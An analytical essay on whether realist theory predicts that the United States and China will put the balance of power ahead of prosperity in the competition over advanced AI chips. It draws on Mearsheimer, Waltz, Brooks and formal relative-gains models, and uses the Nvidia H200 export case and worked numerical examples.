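# Do States Put the Balance of Power Above Prosperity in the Competition over Advanced AI?

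## The question and what would count as an answer

Realism is a family of theories of international politics in which states compete for power because nobody else will protect them. Realists conclude that governments put survival and relative power ahead of prosperity when they cannot have both. On this view, we should expect the governments of the United States and China to race to build advanced artificial intelligence, restrict each other's access to the means of building it, and accept the economic cost.

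Most of the problem arises when a government decides whether to let one of its companies sell advanced AI chips to a rival state, since the sale would earn money but strengthen the rival. The US government has recently allowed some sales with restrictions. *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (BigGo Finance, 2026), an account of a closed-door congressional hearing, reports that the Commerce Department licensed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell nearly 580,000 of its H200 chips to Chinese companies. The Trump administration proposed taking 50% of the revenue, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang proposed 15%, and Huang ultimately accepted 25%. Sales have been small compared with the licensed number because the Chinese government also controls the flow of chips. In November, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*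 (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes an earlier change in US policy, when sales of another Nvidia chip were halted in April 2025 and the decision was reversed three months later.

The chips matter because they supply compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are rules that forbid or license the sale of such goods abroad. If buyer and seller were both American, a court could enforce whatever terms they agreed. No court or police force can hold the Chinese government to a promise about how its army will use an H200. Realists call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements, rather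 than chaos. Anarchy gives each government a reason to watch the balance of power, which is the distribution of military and economic capability among rival states and their efforts to stop any one of them from dominating. The states that matter most are the great powers, those able to put up a serious fight against the strongest state, which here are chiefly the United States and China.

Suppose the sale leaves the United States $10 billion richer and China, whose companies put the chips to work, $15 billion richer. The American absolute gain is $10 billion, regardless of what anyone else gets. Relative gain is the difference between the two sides' gains, so the United States has fallen $5 billion behind. John Mearsheimer (2025), a political scientist at the University of Chicago and the best-known living realist, complains in *War and International Politics* that economists look mainly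 at absolute gains. He cites a 2012 survey in which 85% of leading economists agreed that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and none disagreed. A realist can accept that finding and still object to the trade, because it doesn't cover how much China gained. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book set out the modern form of realism, thought anarchy compels states to ask "Who will gain more?"

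How much this matters for chips depends on how powerful AI becomes. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power, partly through the resources that support national power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI as a possible source of both economic competitiveness and military dominance. Some writers also consider superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or disarm its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this could turn anarchy into hierarchy, with one state on top. If AI is one more useful technology, a shipment of chips is a commercial matter with some military side effects. But if the shipment could help decide which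 state gains a decisive advantage, the $10 billion is very small compared with what is at stake.

### Three readings of "override"

Mearsheimer wrote in a 2025 article that survival concerns "almost always trump prosperity concerns" when the two conflict. In an Athens lecture, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories* (2026), he expected realist logic to win "almost every time". In an interview, *The U.S. Must Prioritize Great Power Competition*, he said that "security always trumps prosperity", but in his next sentence he limited this to cases where survival is at risk. These claims differ slightly, and "override" or "trump" can mean at least three things.

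Some invented figures show the difference. A chip sale brings in $10 billion, and the rival's extra compute lowers the seller's security by two points over the next two years, on whatever scale the seller's defence planners use.

Strict priority is a ranking in which no amount of prosperity makes up for any loss of security. A government with this ranking would refuse the sale even at $100 billion. If two policies are equally safe, it will still choose the one that brings more prosperity.

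Under weighted priority, security counts for more than prosperity, but enough prosperity can outweigh a small loss of security. Suppose officials value each point of security at $3 billion. The two-point loss is then worth $6 billion, so they allow the $10 billion sale for a net gain of $4 billion. They would refuse the sale if the price were $5 billion, or if it reduced security by four points at the original price.

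Alternatively, governments may seek wealth only because it produces power. Mearsheimer relies on this link when he calls economic might the foundation of military might. In that case, whether a government should sell depends on what it does with the proceeds. If they pay for tax cuts that people spend on holidays, the government has given up two points for nothing and should refuse. If they pay for chip factories and laboratories that later add three points, it ends up one point ahead and should agree.

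| Reading | Proceeds go to consumption | Proceeds go to factories and laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Refuse | Refuse |
| Weighted priority | Allow | Allow |
| Wealth only as a source of power | Refuse | Allow |

The refusal in the top right corner is debatable. A government that placed no value on prosperity might still accept two dangerous years in exchange for greater safety afterwards. If strict priority allows that exchange, a government that follows it would make the same choice here as one that wants wealth only for power, and we could not tell the two apart by their behaviour in such cases.

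Slenzok (2025) argues against strict priority in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, claiming that Mearsheimer's conclusions require governments to treat security as a "non-exchangeable" good. Resources are scarce, so a government gives up something else it wanted for every missile it buys. Each extra unit of security is also worth less than the one before. Officials must therefore decide how much prosperity to give up for how much more security, and the general importance of security does not settle that. Slenzok compares security to health, which people need for almost everything else they want but still do not protect at the expense of everything else. He concedes that an actor could prefer security every time without contradicting economics, but he objects to assuming that most governments do.

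That objection is strongest when a state is already safe and the loss is small, as in an ordinary chip sale. It is much weaker if one side expects a decisive advantage soon, because a state could then lose much of its security at once.

Mearsheimer's "almost" is consistent with two views. The exceptions might arise because governments weigh security against money, or because other forces sometimes get in the way of governments that rank security strictly first. In Athens he came close to the second view. He said that theories simplify, and that his leaves out domestic politics, which sometimes decides a case anyway.

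### Why the ranking is hard to observe

Most policies serve both prosperity and the balance of power. A subsidy for domestic chip factories creates jobs and secures a supply of military electronics, and a government could want it for either reason. Some retreats also serve both goals. Mearsheimer recounts that President Trump threatened China with very high tariffs in early 2025 and backed down after the Chinese government threatened to cut off rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses. The American defence industry also relies on those metals, so the retreat protected arms production as well as prosperity.

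Officials' statements do not settle the question either. Someone who wants to shield a domestic industry from competition has good reason to cite national security, and someone who wants to help an exporter can argue that foreign sales keep a rival dependent. The 25% revenue share illustrates the difficulty, because it could be the same whether or not the administration saw a security risk. It raises money but does not make the chips less dangerous. If the administration thought the H200 was a real threat in Chinese hands, it accepted a security risk in exchange for revenue, which is a clear case of weighted priority. If it thought the chip was harmless, it faced no conflict between security and revenue.

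The word "survival" is also a problem because Mearsheimer defines it broadly. He says a state survives if it keeps its territory, population and resources and can still run its own policy at home and abroad. He uses a broad definition because states plainly compete over far more than avoiding total defeat. But under this definition, reliance on a foreign supplier can count as a threat to survival, and a determined reader could describe nearly any industrial policy as a survival policy.

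The size of the economic loss also matters. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter would come to about $10 billion over a year, roughly 0.03% of an American economy that produces more than $30 trillion. A government that cared mostly about prosperity might give up that much for a modest gain in security, so a refusal to allow the sales would be little evidence of how it ranks the two. The loss is much more significant for Nvidia, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, on the major changes that national security is making to its market. But the loss would be large for the United States only if the damage spread to research, employment or the wider AI industry.

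### A fair test

A policy is good evidence about how a government ranks the two goals only if it meets three conditions:

1. The goals must conflict. The option that makes the country richer has to differ from the option that makes it safer.
2. The government must know that they conflict. Officials who sell chips in the honest belief that the chips are harmless have revealed something about their judgement, and nothing about their priorities.
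3. The cost must be large, and it must fall on the country as a whole.

Evidence that a government knowingly gave up a great deal of wealth for a little security would support the realist claim. If a government knowingly accepts a real loss of security for money, it does not give security strict priority, though it may well give it weighted priority. Refusals are harder to interpret, because refusing to trade security for one particular sum is consistent with both kinds of priority. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether the government keeps refusing as the sum rises. The idea that governments want wealth only for power is best tested where money cannot easily become power, such as when household consumption rises but industry and the military stay the same.

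The condition about knowledge is the hardest to meet with AI. Nobody can be sure how much military capability a given quantity of compute will yield, or when. Even if two officials both rank security first, one who thinks superintelligence is decades away may approve a sale that one who expects it in two years would block. So evidence of what officials believed at the time is more useful than the decision alone.

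We can also observe two governments in the H200 case. Chinese officials can use American chips to gain compute and growth now, but this means relying on a supplier that a rival government can shut off. The same three conditions apply to their choice.

### Prediction and advice

The claim that states put survival first is a prediction, while the claim that they should is advice and needs different support. Mearsheimer insists on this distinction. He calls realism an explanatory theory and wants people to judge it by the historical record, not by what they would like to be true. He also gives a lot of advice. For example, he says the United States should never have helped China grow rich in the 1990s and 2000s, but it did, which is a problem for the prediction. If the structure of world politics makes states behave as realists expect, they should do so without any realists in office. *Fireside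 Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025) calls it inconsistent to think that putting more realists in power would change anything.

A questioner in Athens pressed Mearsheimer on much the same point. Mearsheimer answered in part that there was only one great power from the early 1990s until about 2017, so no great-power politics constrained it, and that containment of China followed once that period ended. This answer preserves the prediction by limiting it to times when a great power has a rival. The competition over advanced AI meets that condition, so it is a fair test of the theory.

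Critics disagree about how much advice the theory contains. A review from Russia Matters attributes to offensive realism the view that states are likely to maximise their relative power and are justified in doing so, which mixes prediction with advice. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, finds too little guidance, because policymakers can learn from the theory what survival rules out but get little help dealing with the consequences. Separating prediction from advice is useful for AI because a person can believe both that the two governments will race and that racing would be a disaster, and evidence for the first belief is not an argument against the second.

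### The main positions

- Offensive realists, Mearsheimer above all, hold that states seek as much power as they can safely get, and that survival therefore beats prosperity almost every time the two clash.
- Defensive realists also start from anarchy but think states want only enough power to be secure, a split that The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes in reviewing Mearsheimer's 2001 book.
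- Liberal theorists of economic interdependence, meaning trade and investment ties that would be costly for both sides to break, expect those costs to restrain governments, a belief that the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace* (2026) reports and doubts.
- Some writers on AI argue that fear for survival will drive a race, because no state can risk a rival reaching a decisive advantage first.
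- Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states which put survival first should cooperate to control superintelligence, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.
- Those who look inside the state, as Slenzok does, expect policy to follow the interests of leaders and organised groups, including their profits and their chances of staying in office.

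## The realist case that survival comes before prosperity

Older realists traced rivalry between states to human nature. Hans Morgenthau, the best known of them, thought that a rational statesman always strives for more power and that power is an end in itself. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) kept power at the centre of world politics but treated it as a means: "The ultimate concern of states is not for power but for security." His theory, called neorealism or structural realism, holds that anarchy and the distribution of power shape what states do more than leaders or ideology do.

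Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that security is the highest end under anarchy, because a state can safely pursue tranquillity, profit or power only once its survival is assured. He did not claim that every government behaves accordingly. The political scientist Stephen Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), points out that Waltz compared states to firms. A firm's owner is free to care about something other than profit, but the market may punish the firm for it. A government is equally free to neglect its defences, and Waltz even allowed that some states might value a merger with their neighbours above their own separate existence. One government choosing money over safety therefore does not refute his theory, though many doing so without coming to harm would be much stronger evidence against it.

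Mearsheimer built a more explicit argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He restated it in a chapter on China that he added in 2014, which also appeared as an article. There Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, starts from five assumptions:

1. States are the main actors in world politics, and no higher authority stands above them.
2. Every state has some offensive military capability.
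3. No state can be certain what another intends, least of all what it will intend in the future.
4. States rank survival as their most important goal.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they are reasonably good at finding strategies that help them survive.

A government that accepts the first three assumptions has reason to be afraid. Its neighbour can hurt it and might someday want to, and nobody will come to help. In Athens, Mearsheimer compared this to calling 911 and getting no answer. A rational government therefore wants to be far stronger than anyone who might attack it. The best it can hope for is regional hegemony, which means dominating its own part of the world, as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, while preventing any rival from dominating another region.

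Mearsheimer's ranking of survival above prosperity rests on his fourth assumption, that survival comes first. The first three assumptions, which concern anarchy, weapons and uncertainty, imply that a government is in some danger but do not establish how much it should give up to be safer. His one reason for putting survival first is that a state that does not survive cannot pursue any other goal. The first three assumptions then connect survival to the balance of power, because a government that cannot trust its rivals has to treat their growing strength as a danger.

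### Survival as a precondition

A state must survive in order to prosper, but it doesn't follow that its government should refuse every small risk to its survival. Most people drive to work despite a small risk of dying on the way, even though they have to be alive to spend their salary.

Suppose a country has a 99% chance of surviving the next decade, and its prosperity will be 100 if it survives and zero if it does not. Its expected prosperity is 99. A trade deal would raise prosperity to 101 if the country survives, but lower its chance of survival to 98.9%. Expected prosperity would rise to about 99.9, so the government should take the deal, even though prosperity depends entirely on survival.

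A realist could object that survival is worth more than the prosperity it makes possible. If we give survival a separate value of 900 on the same scale, the country's prospects are worth 990 without the deal and 989.99 with it, so the government should narrowly refuse. If the deal raised prosperity to 102, the government should accept. For any finite value of survival, some economic gain is large enough to justify the risk. If the value were infinite, prosperity would matter only when two policies gave exactly the same odds of survival, which would be rare because almost every policy, even the school budget, changes those odds a little. No prominent realist thinks states behave like that. As Brooks notes, Waltz accepted that states spend nowhere near all their resources on security.

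The same arithmetic explains why the ranking looks strict in an emergency. If a deal cut the chance of survival from 99% to 79%, prosperity would have to rise from 100 to more than 350 to make up for it, and no trade agreement raises it that much. So Mearsheimer's reason is good support for weighted priority, and for something close to strict priority when the danger is great, but not for strict priority in ordinary cases.

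Survival is also hard to rank above prosperity because a state under anarchy needs both a strong military and a productive economy to pay for it. Brooks complains that Waltz avoided choosing between them by listing economic growth and military strength side by side as ways to balance a rival. North Korea has put its military far ahead of its economy, while the British government in the mid-1930s protected the economy even though this left the country less ready for war. Both states wanted to survive, so a theory that explains their policies by that goal alone explains very little about either.

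### Possibility and probability

Brooks pointed out that strict priority for survival over prosperity also makes sense only if governments respond to the mere possibility of attack, however unlikely. Waltz and Mearsheimer assume that they do. Other realists, whom Brooks calls postclassical, assume that governments respond to the probability of attack. His main example is Robert Gilpin.

A hypothetical government can spend a sum of money on either arms or industry. The invented figures below stand for how well its country does overall.

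| Choice | If the rival attacks | If the rival stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | 70 | 90 |
| Industry | 20 | 110 |

A government that looks only at the worst case compares the value of arms if it is attacked, 70, with that of industry, 20, and buys arms. This rule is called minimax, because it minimises the maximum loss, and Brooks suggests it as one way to understand neorealism. The rule doesn't depend on the chance of an attack, so the government would buy arms even if that chance were one in a million. A government that weighs outcomes by their probability would buy arms only if the chance of attack were above about 29%. At 5%, industry has an expected value of 105.5 and arms 89.

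Only the first government gives survival strict priority over prosperity. Both live under anarchy, which is why Brooks concludes that Waltz's explanations rest mostly on the worst-case assumption and much less on anarchy. The first government also prefers readiness today to growth that could support a larger army in twenty years, while the second will often accept some danger now to be stronger later. The second still cares about power, because Gilpin's states want economic resources largely for the power they bring.

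Brooks also considers a psychological explanation. Experiments on choice suggest that people will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to zero than from 20% to 10%. If leaders share this tendency, they may act almost as strict priority predicts when they see a chance to remove a danger completely. The explanation would then be how people handle risk rather than the structure of world politics.

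Brooks used Ukraine as a test case. The country had inherited about 1,900 nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, and it had border disputes with a much stronger Russia. In 1993 Mearsheimer predicted that Ukraine would keep a nuclear deterrent whatever the West did. But the weapons were expensive to maintain, and Ukraine would have lost aid and trade by keeping them. The United States pledged more than $900 million in direct assistance, and Russia offered to forgive a multibillion-dollar oil and gas debt. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in June 1996.

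Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with the claim that states always put survival before prosperity, since it had a real enemy next door and acted partly for economic reasons. Neorealists reply that states may make such choices but will suffer for their mistakes, and Russia's later war against Ukraine makes that reply look more plausible than it did in 1997. The war supports neorealism as advice about what states should do, even though neorealists were wrong about what Ukraine would do.

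Brooks also used Germany and Japan to compare the two kinds of realism. Some neorealists expected both countries to build up their forces against the United States once the Cold War ended, as a precaution. Instead, German defence spending fell every year from 1990, Japan planned cuts, and both reaffirmed their alliances with Washington. Brooks thought it was too early to be sure. Nearly thirty years later, Mearsheimer himself places Japan firmly in the American camp.

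### Why realists distrust estimates of intentions

Neorealists reply that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to rely on them. Mearsheimer draws on his time in US Air Force intelligence, where analysts could count Soviet missiles, aircraft and armoured divisions quite accurately but never agreed on what Soviet leaders intended. Even if they had, he says, those intentions could have changed overnight.

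He used this argument against Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, in a debate published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Brzezinski thought China was clearly assimilating into the international system and that its leaders seemed to realise that trying to dislodge the United States would be futile. Mearsheimer answered that China could not rise peacefully. He now says he asked Brzezinski what China's intentions would be in twenty or thirty years, given that nobody could say who would be in charge by then.

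The other half of the reply concerns wealth. In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) writes that populous, rich countries "invariably" turn economic power into military power. If so, a rival's growth is dangerous even while its army is small and its diplomats are friendly. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms, wanted the country to speak softly as it grew, to avoid frightening the United States and Japan. Mearsheimer thinks the soft speech did not matter because American officials would watch China's economy.

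Japan does not fit the word "invariably" well, since it is both populous and rich but kept its military small for decades. A realist can reasonably answer that Japan could do this only because American forces protected it, but that means whether wealth leads to arms depends on circumstances.

The argument from uncertain intentions also has limits. Mearsheimer's fifth assumption requires leaders to think strategically, which he says in *Tragedy* includes considering what other states want. They can hardly do that if other states' aims are completely unknowable. A government that cannot tell whether the chance of war is 5% or 15% still knows that it is not 90%. Such uncertainty is a good reason to keep a wide margin of safety, particularly over decades. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, treats great-power competition as endemic to the whole period since 1800,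 and that record is a reason to distrust very low estimates, though not to ignore estimates altogether.

### How much power is enough

Structural realists agree that states seek power to be secure. According to The National Interest, they disagree about whether states "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for what is good enough. Defensive realists think states do, or at least should. Offensive realists think states keep seeking more power, because nobody knows how much will be enough in twenty years.

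Defensive realists rely on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond. They argue that, past a certain point, gaining more power makes a state more enemies. Mearsheimer's own cases give this view some support. France under Napoleon, Germany in both world wars and imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions, and all were defeated. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were weak.

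According to Rendall (2022), defensive realists usually attribute such gambles by great powers to interest groups, militarism or misguided ideology within the state. Critics call these explanations ad hoc because they bring in causes that structural realism leaves out. Offensive realists offer the simpler explanation that expansion often does make a state safer. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of *Tragedy*, Glenn Snyder called the theory "a major theoretical advance" but disagreed with its pessimism.

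Brooks thinks this dispute also comes down to whether states act on the possibility of aggression or on its probability. A government that fears the worst from any rising power will want to weaken it early. One that asks how likely aggression is will also look at technology, geography and the economic cost of conquest, and will often find that it is safe enough. Brooks's division doesn't exactly match the usual one, because writers usually count Waltz as a defensive realist, while Brooks puts him with the worst-case thinkers.

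This disagreement greatly affects how freely a government that ranks security first can pursue prosperity. In defensive realism, such a government can reach a point where it has enough power and can pursue wealth freely, whereas in offensive realism it keeps finding uses for more power until it dominates its region, and even then it must watch for rivals elsewhere.

### Trade as a restraint

*Will China's Rise Lead to War?* (2011) describes a debate between pessimistic realists and optimistic liberals, who think an open international order can accommodate China peacefully. Mearsheimer's 2014 chapter sets out the economic part of the liberal case, which is that China, Japan and the United States depend on one another for their prosperity and a war would ruin it. On this view, because the public expects growth, leaders who want to keep their jobs will avoid war and moderate their rivalry even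 in peacetime.

Mearsheimer grants that concern for prosperity can sometimes dampen enthusiasm for war, but he doubts that it can keep the peace for long. The European great powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and went to war anyway. He argues that they did so because Germany wanted to stop Russia's rise and dominate Europe. Chinese leaders say they would fight if Taiwan declared independence, even though they expect a war to damage their economy. A state in economic trouble may also have little to lose by fighting. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because Kuwait's overproduction of oil was driving down Iraq's profits.

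These cases are good evidence that trade does not reliably prevent war, but weaker evidence that survival outranks prosperity. Mearsheimer attributes China's position on Taiwan largely to nationalism, so motives other than security can also outweigh economic interest, and Iraq's motive was itself partly economic. Mearsheimer also cites research showing that enemies often keep trading during wars, even all-out ones, and concludes that a state can fight a trading partner without ruining itself. But a government that trades with an enemy in wartime risks strengthening that enemy for economic gain, which is hard to reconcile with putting the balance of power first.

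In this chapter he writes that political calculations "often trump" economic ones, then makes the stronger claim that this is certainly true of national security, because survival is "invariably" at stake there. But governments treat many issues as national security, and most of them do not threaten the state's existence. If survival is only sometimes at stake, his argument covers wars and major shifts in power, but not every restriction on trade.

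### American engagement with China

In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer says he thinks that helping China grow for roughly 25 years after the Cold War may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. He notes that when the Cold War ended, China's income per person was one seventy-fifth of America's. But its population was nearly five times as large, so fast growth would eventually make it a giant.

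He argues that American leaders should have ended China's "most favoured nation" status, which gave it the best available trade terms, and negotiated harsher ones. They should also have kept China out of the World Trade Organization, which it joined in 2001, and strictly controlled exports of advanced technology while Chinese companies were still mainly copying. He would have accepted worse terms for the United States too, because China's much smaller economy would have suffered more. This reasoning applies the idea of relative gains. Another realist, Joseph Grieco, expressed the same concern as a formula for how much a partner's larger gain reduces the value of a state's own gain.

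RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) replied that stifling China's rise was never an option, and warned that Mearsheimer's claims could make the rivalry more dangerous. Mearsheimer partly agrees, as he expects that China would still have become a great power, but much later and weaker. The remaining dispute is about how much the United States could have delayed China's rise, and what it would have had to sacrifice to do so.

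Four administrations chose engagement instead, which Mearsheimer blames on liberal ideas. American leaders believed that trade would make China democratic and cooperative, and business groups lobbied hard for access to its market. If the leaders sincerely believed this, they saw no conflict between wealth and security, so their choice is weak evidence of how they ranked the two. But it suggests that leaders' beliefs can shape policy towards a future rival for decades, whereas structural realism gives such beliefs a minor role.

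Events since 2017 fit Mearsheimer's view better. The first Trump administration started a trade war and targeted the technology company Huawei, and President Biden, a long-standing supporter of engagement, promised "extreme competition". Mearsheimer's 2014 chapter correctly predicted this turn but got some of the alliances wrong. He had expected Russia and India to join the United States in containing China. By 2026 he described Russia as China's close ally and India as leaning slightly towards China, and he blamed American mistakes for both.

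In a January 2026 interview, the editor of the journal *Horizons* asked Mearsheimer how much economic pain the great powers would bear to secure their supply lines. He did not give an amount. He said that interdependence operates largely "on the margins" of war and peace, and that American reliance on Chinese rare earths had given Beijing leverage: "it has bought us a strategic liability." On this view, states can use trade ties as weapons in the competition, and a government that understands this will accept economic losses to escape them.

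Elsewhere in the interview he said that Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia have moved towards Washington despite their trade with China, while governments in much of Southeast Asia still hedge between the two powers because they feel less threatened. This account is sensible, but it makes policy depend on how serious the threat seems. Governments that behave this way are weighing probabilities, as Brooks's postclassical realists would expect, and the priority they give security varies with the threat.

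## When relative gains matter: models and earlier rivalries

If the priority states give to security varies with the threat, a useful theory should predict when a government will turn down a profitable deal because its rival gains more. Several political scientists worked on this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They disagreed, but stated their assumptions precisely enough for others to compare them with real trade disputes.

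### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco was responding to Robert Keohane, the best-known theorist of neoliberal institutionalism. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane assumed, much as realists did, that states are self-interested, but argued that they could still cooperate. Governments might cheat on their agreements, but international institutions could make cheating easier to detect and more damaging to a government's reputation. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco said that Keohane had misunderstood what worries states. He argued that a government may reject a deal it fully expects its partner to honour, simply because the partner would gain more from it.

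Grieco put this worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state accepts the deal if U is above zero.

Suppose a deal would bring one state 10 and its rival 30. The gap is 20, so U = 10 − 20k. If k is 0.2, the deal is worth 6 to the state, and it accepts. If k is 0.8, the deal is worth −6, and the state refuses even though it would gain 10. At k = 0.5, the state is indifferent.

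In general, a state refuses once k exceeds its own gain divided by the gap. The earlier imaginary chip sale, worth $10 billion to the United States and $15 billion to China, has a threshold of 2. The American government would refuse only if it minded each dollar of the gap more than losing two dollars of its own. So unequal gains alone are not enough to prevent a deal, even when a government cares a lot about them.

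The formula also describes a weighted priority. Even if k is 3, a state's own gain of more than 60 would outweigh a gap of 20.

Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, because a friend today may be an enemy later. He expected it to be higher when:

- the partner is a long-standing adversary
- the deal concerns security more than economic welfare
- the state's own power has been declining
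- the partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities, and use those capabilities to get its way on other issues.

The Open University's *China and the USA* makes a similar point, that even many realists expect relative gains to matter greatly only in sensitive relationships, such as one with a powerful and hostile rival. Sales of advanced AI chips to China would score high on most of the factors Grieco lists. But nobody has measured k for any government, and it is circular to infer a high k from a government's refusal of a deal and then use it to explain that refusal. The formula is useful only if analysts can use Grieco's list to predict which deals will fail.

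Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula allows deals that his prose rules out. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. Lieshout tried a deal that gives the state 25 and its partner 60, with k at 0.7. The result is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, so the state joins even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout treated this as a defect in the formula. It could equally be a reason to prefer the formula to the prose, since states often sign unequal deals.

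His other, more damaging objection is that Grieco compares a deal with zero, while a government has to compare it with whatever happens if it refuses. A state may hate that an ally gains more from their alliance, Lieshout says, and still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The same is true of commerce. If the rival in the first example can gain 25 by buying similar goods from someone else, refusing is worth −25k to the seller, while selling is worth 10 − 20k, which is better for every value of k. Even a government that is terrified of its rival should therefore make the sale, unless it can stop the other suppliers too.

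### Powell: can a lead be used in war?

Grieco treated concern for relative gains as part of what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived it from the circumstances states face. The states in his model care only about their own absolute gains, but a state that gets ahead can later use its advantage to attack.

In a simplified version, states A and B start with 100 each. A deal would give A 10 and B 30, leaving them with 110 and 130. Suppose this lead gives B a 60% chance of winning a war, and the winner takes the combined 240. B can then expect 144 from attacking, less the cost of fighting. Without the deal, they are evenly matched, so neither can profit from a war.

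| | War costs each side 5 | War costs each side 20 |
|---|---|---|
| B's expected result from attacking | 139 | 124 |
| B's result from peace | 130 | 130 |
| A's expected result if it takes the deal | 91 | 110 |
| A's result if it refuses | 100 | 100 |
| A's best choice | Refuse | Accept |

When the cost of war is below 14, B will attack, so A does better to refuse the deal. Above 14, B leaves A alone and A can keep its 10. A's preferences are the same in both columns, and it never minds B's wealth for its own sake. Someone who saw only the refusal might conclude that A had a k above 0.5, but this apparent k would disappear once the cost of war rose above 14.

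This example leaves out the cost of weapons. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. When a state pays for arms to deter an attack, peace becomes less valuable to it. That makes it more threatening to others and leads to more arming. In the example, if B had to keep spending 20 on arms for as long as the rivalry lasted, peace would leave it with only 110. A war that costs 20 would then look better than peace, because victory would end the expense.

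Trade can also change how much states arm. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) found that trade between adversaries reduces each side's incentive to arm if the other side's arming stays the same. Adversaries with similar resources gain from trade and waste less on weapons. When their resources are very different, trade can lead one of them to arm more and may not be worth having. A later survey, *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), treats the effect of trade on war as dependent on such conditions.

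### Snidal: how many rivals are there?

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal assumed that states care about relative gains and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. He concluded that the concern is a serious obstacle when there are only two states, but that it weakens quickly as the number of states grows.

The same deal gives 10 to A and 30 to B, and we assume that A cares only about its position relative to each other state. The deal puts A 20 behind B but 10 ahead of every state outside it.

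| Number of states | Change against B | Change against all the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 5 | −20 | +30 | +10 |

With five states, A should take the deal even though it has no interest in absolute gains. With only three, it may still have to, because the other two could cooperate without it and leave it behind. If A refuses and a third state, C, signs in its place, A falls 30 behind B and 10 behind C, for a total of −40, which is much worse than the −10 it would get by signing.

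This depends on A giving every state equal weight. If only B could invade, a lead over three small countries adds little to A's security. If A weighed its position against B three times as heavily as its position against each other state, it would need nine states before the total turned positive.

### Two powers with nuclear weapons

The two models give different results for a contest between two nuclear-armed powers. For Snidal this is close to the worst case, because neither side can make up for its losses to the other by gaining on third parties. In Powell's model, concern about relative gains should be weak. If an attacker would lose 500 to nuclear retaliation in the example, B would stay at peace even if it were certain to win.

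Powell's model is more useful here because it explains why states would worry about the gap in the first place. The number of rivals hardly matters if a lead cannot be used against any of them. In the model, that worry depends on the cost of war. If a decisive advantage in AI let one state disarm the other before it could retaliate, the pair would move from the right-hand column of Powell's table, where the cost of war is high, to the left, where it is low. A lead can also be useful without a war between the two powers, for instance in pressuring a smaller neighbour or in a naval standoff that neither side expects to turn nuclear.

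Grieco relied on something like this in his replies. He expected relative gains to matter even between countries that would never fight, because states fear being dominated by a partner as well as being invaded by one. In 1993 he argued that Snidal's encouraging result came more from the model's assumptions than from the number of states. He had already suggested in 1988 that a worried state might welcome more partners, because good terms with weak ones could offset bad terms with a strong one. His position was therefore closer to Snidal's than their dispute suggests.

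Keohane conceded in 1993 that relative gains matter under some conditions, mainly when few states are involved and a partner could later use its gains against the others. He denied that they always matter. He also thought much of the evidence for them could reflect ordinary bargaining. A government that rejects 10 when its partner would get 30 may be holding out for 20 each simply because it wants more for itself.

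We could tell the two apart by offering the government a final choice between a deal that gives it 10 and its partner 30, and one that gives each of them 8. A haggler would take the 10, while by Grieco's formula any state with a k above 0.1 would take the 8. So the best evidence for a concern with relative gains is a government that accepts less for itself to hold its partner back. If it does so because it fears the partner's future military power, it is also putting security ahead of prosperity.

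### The Tokyo Round

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his theory on trade between the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Tokyo Round of trade talks had ended in 1979 with several codes against non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to trade other than import taxes. Grieco followed how the two sides applied these codes during the 1980s.

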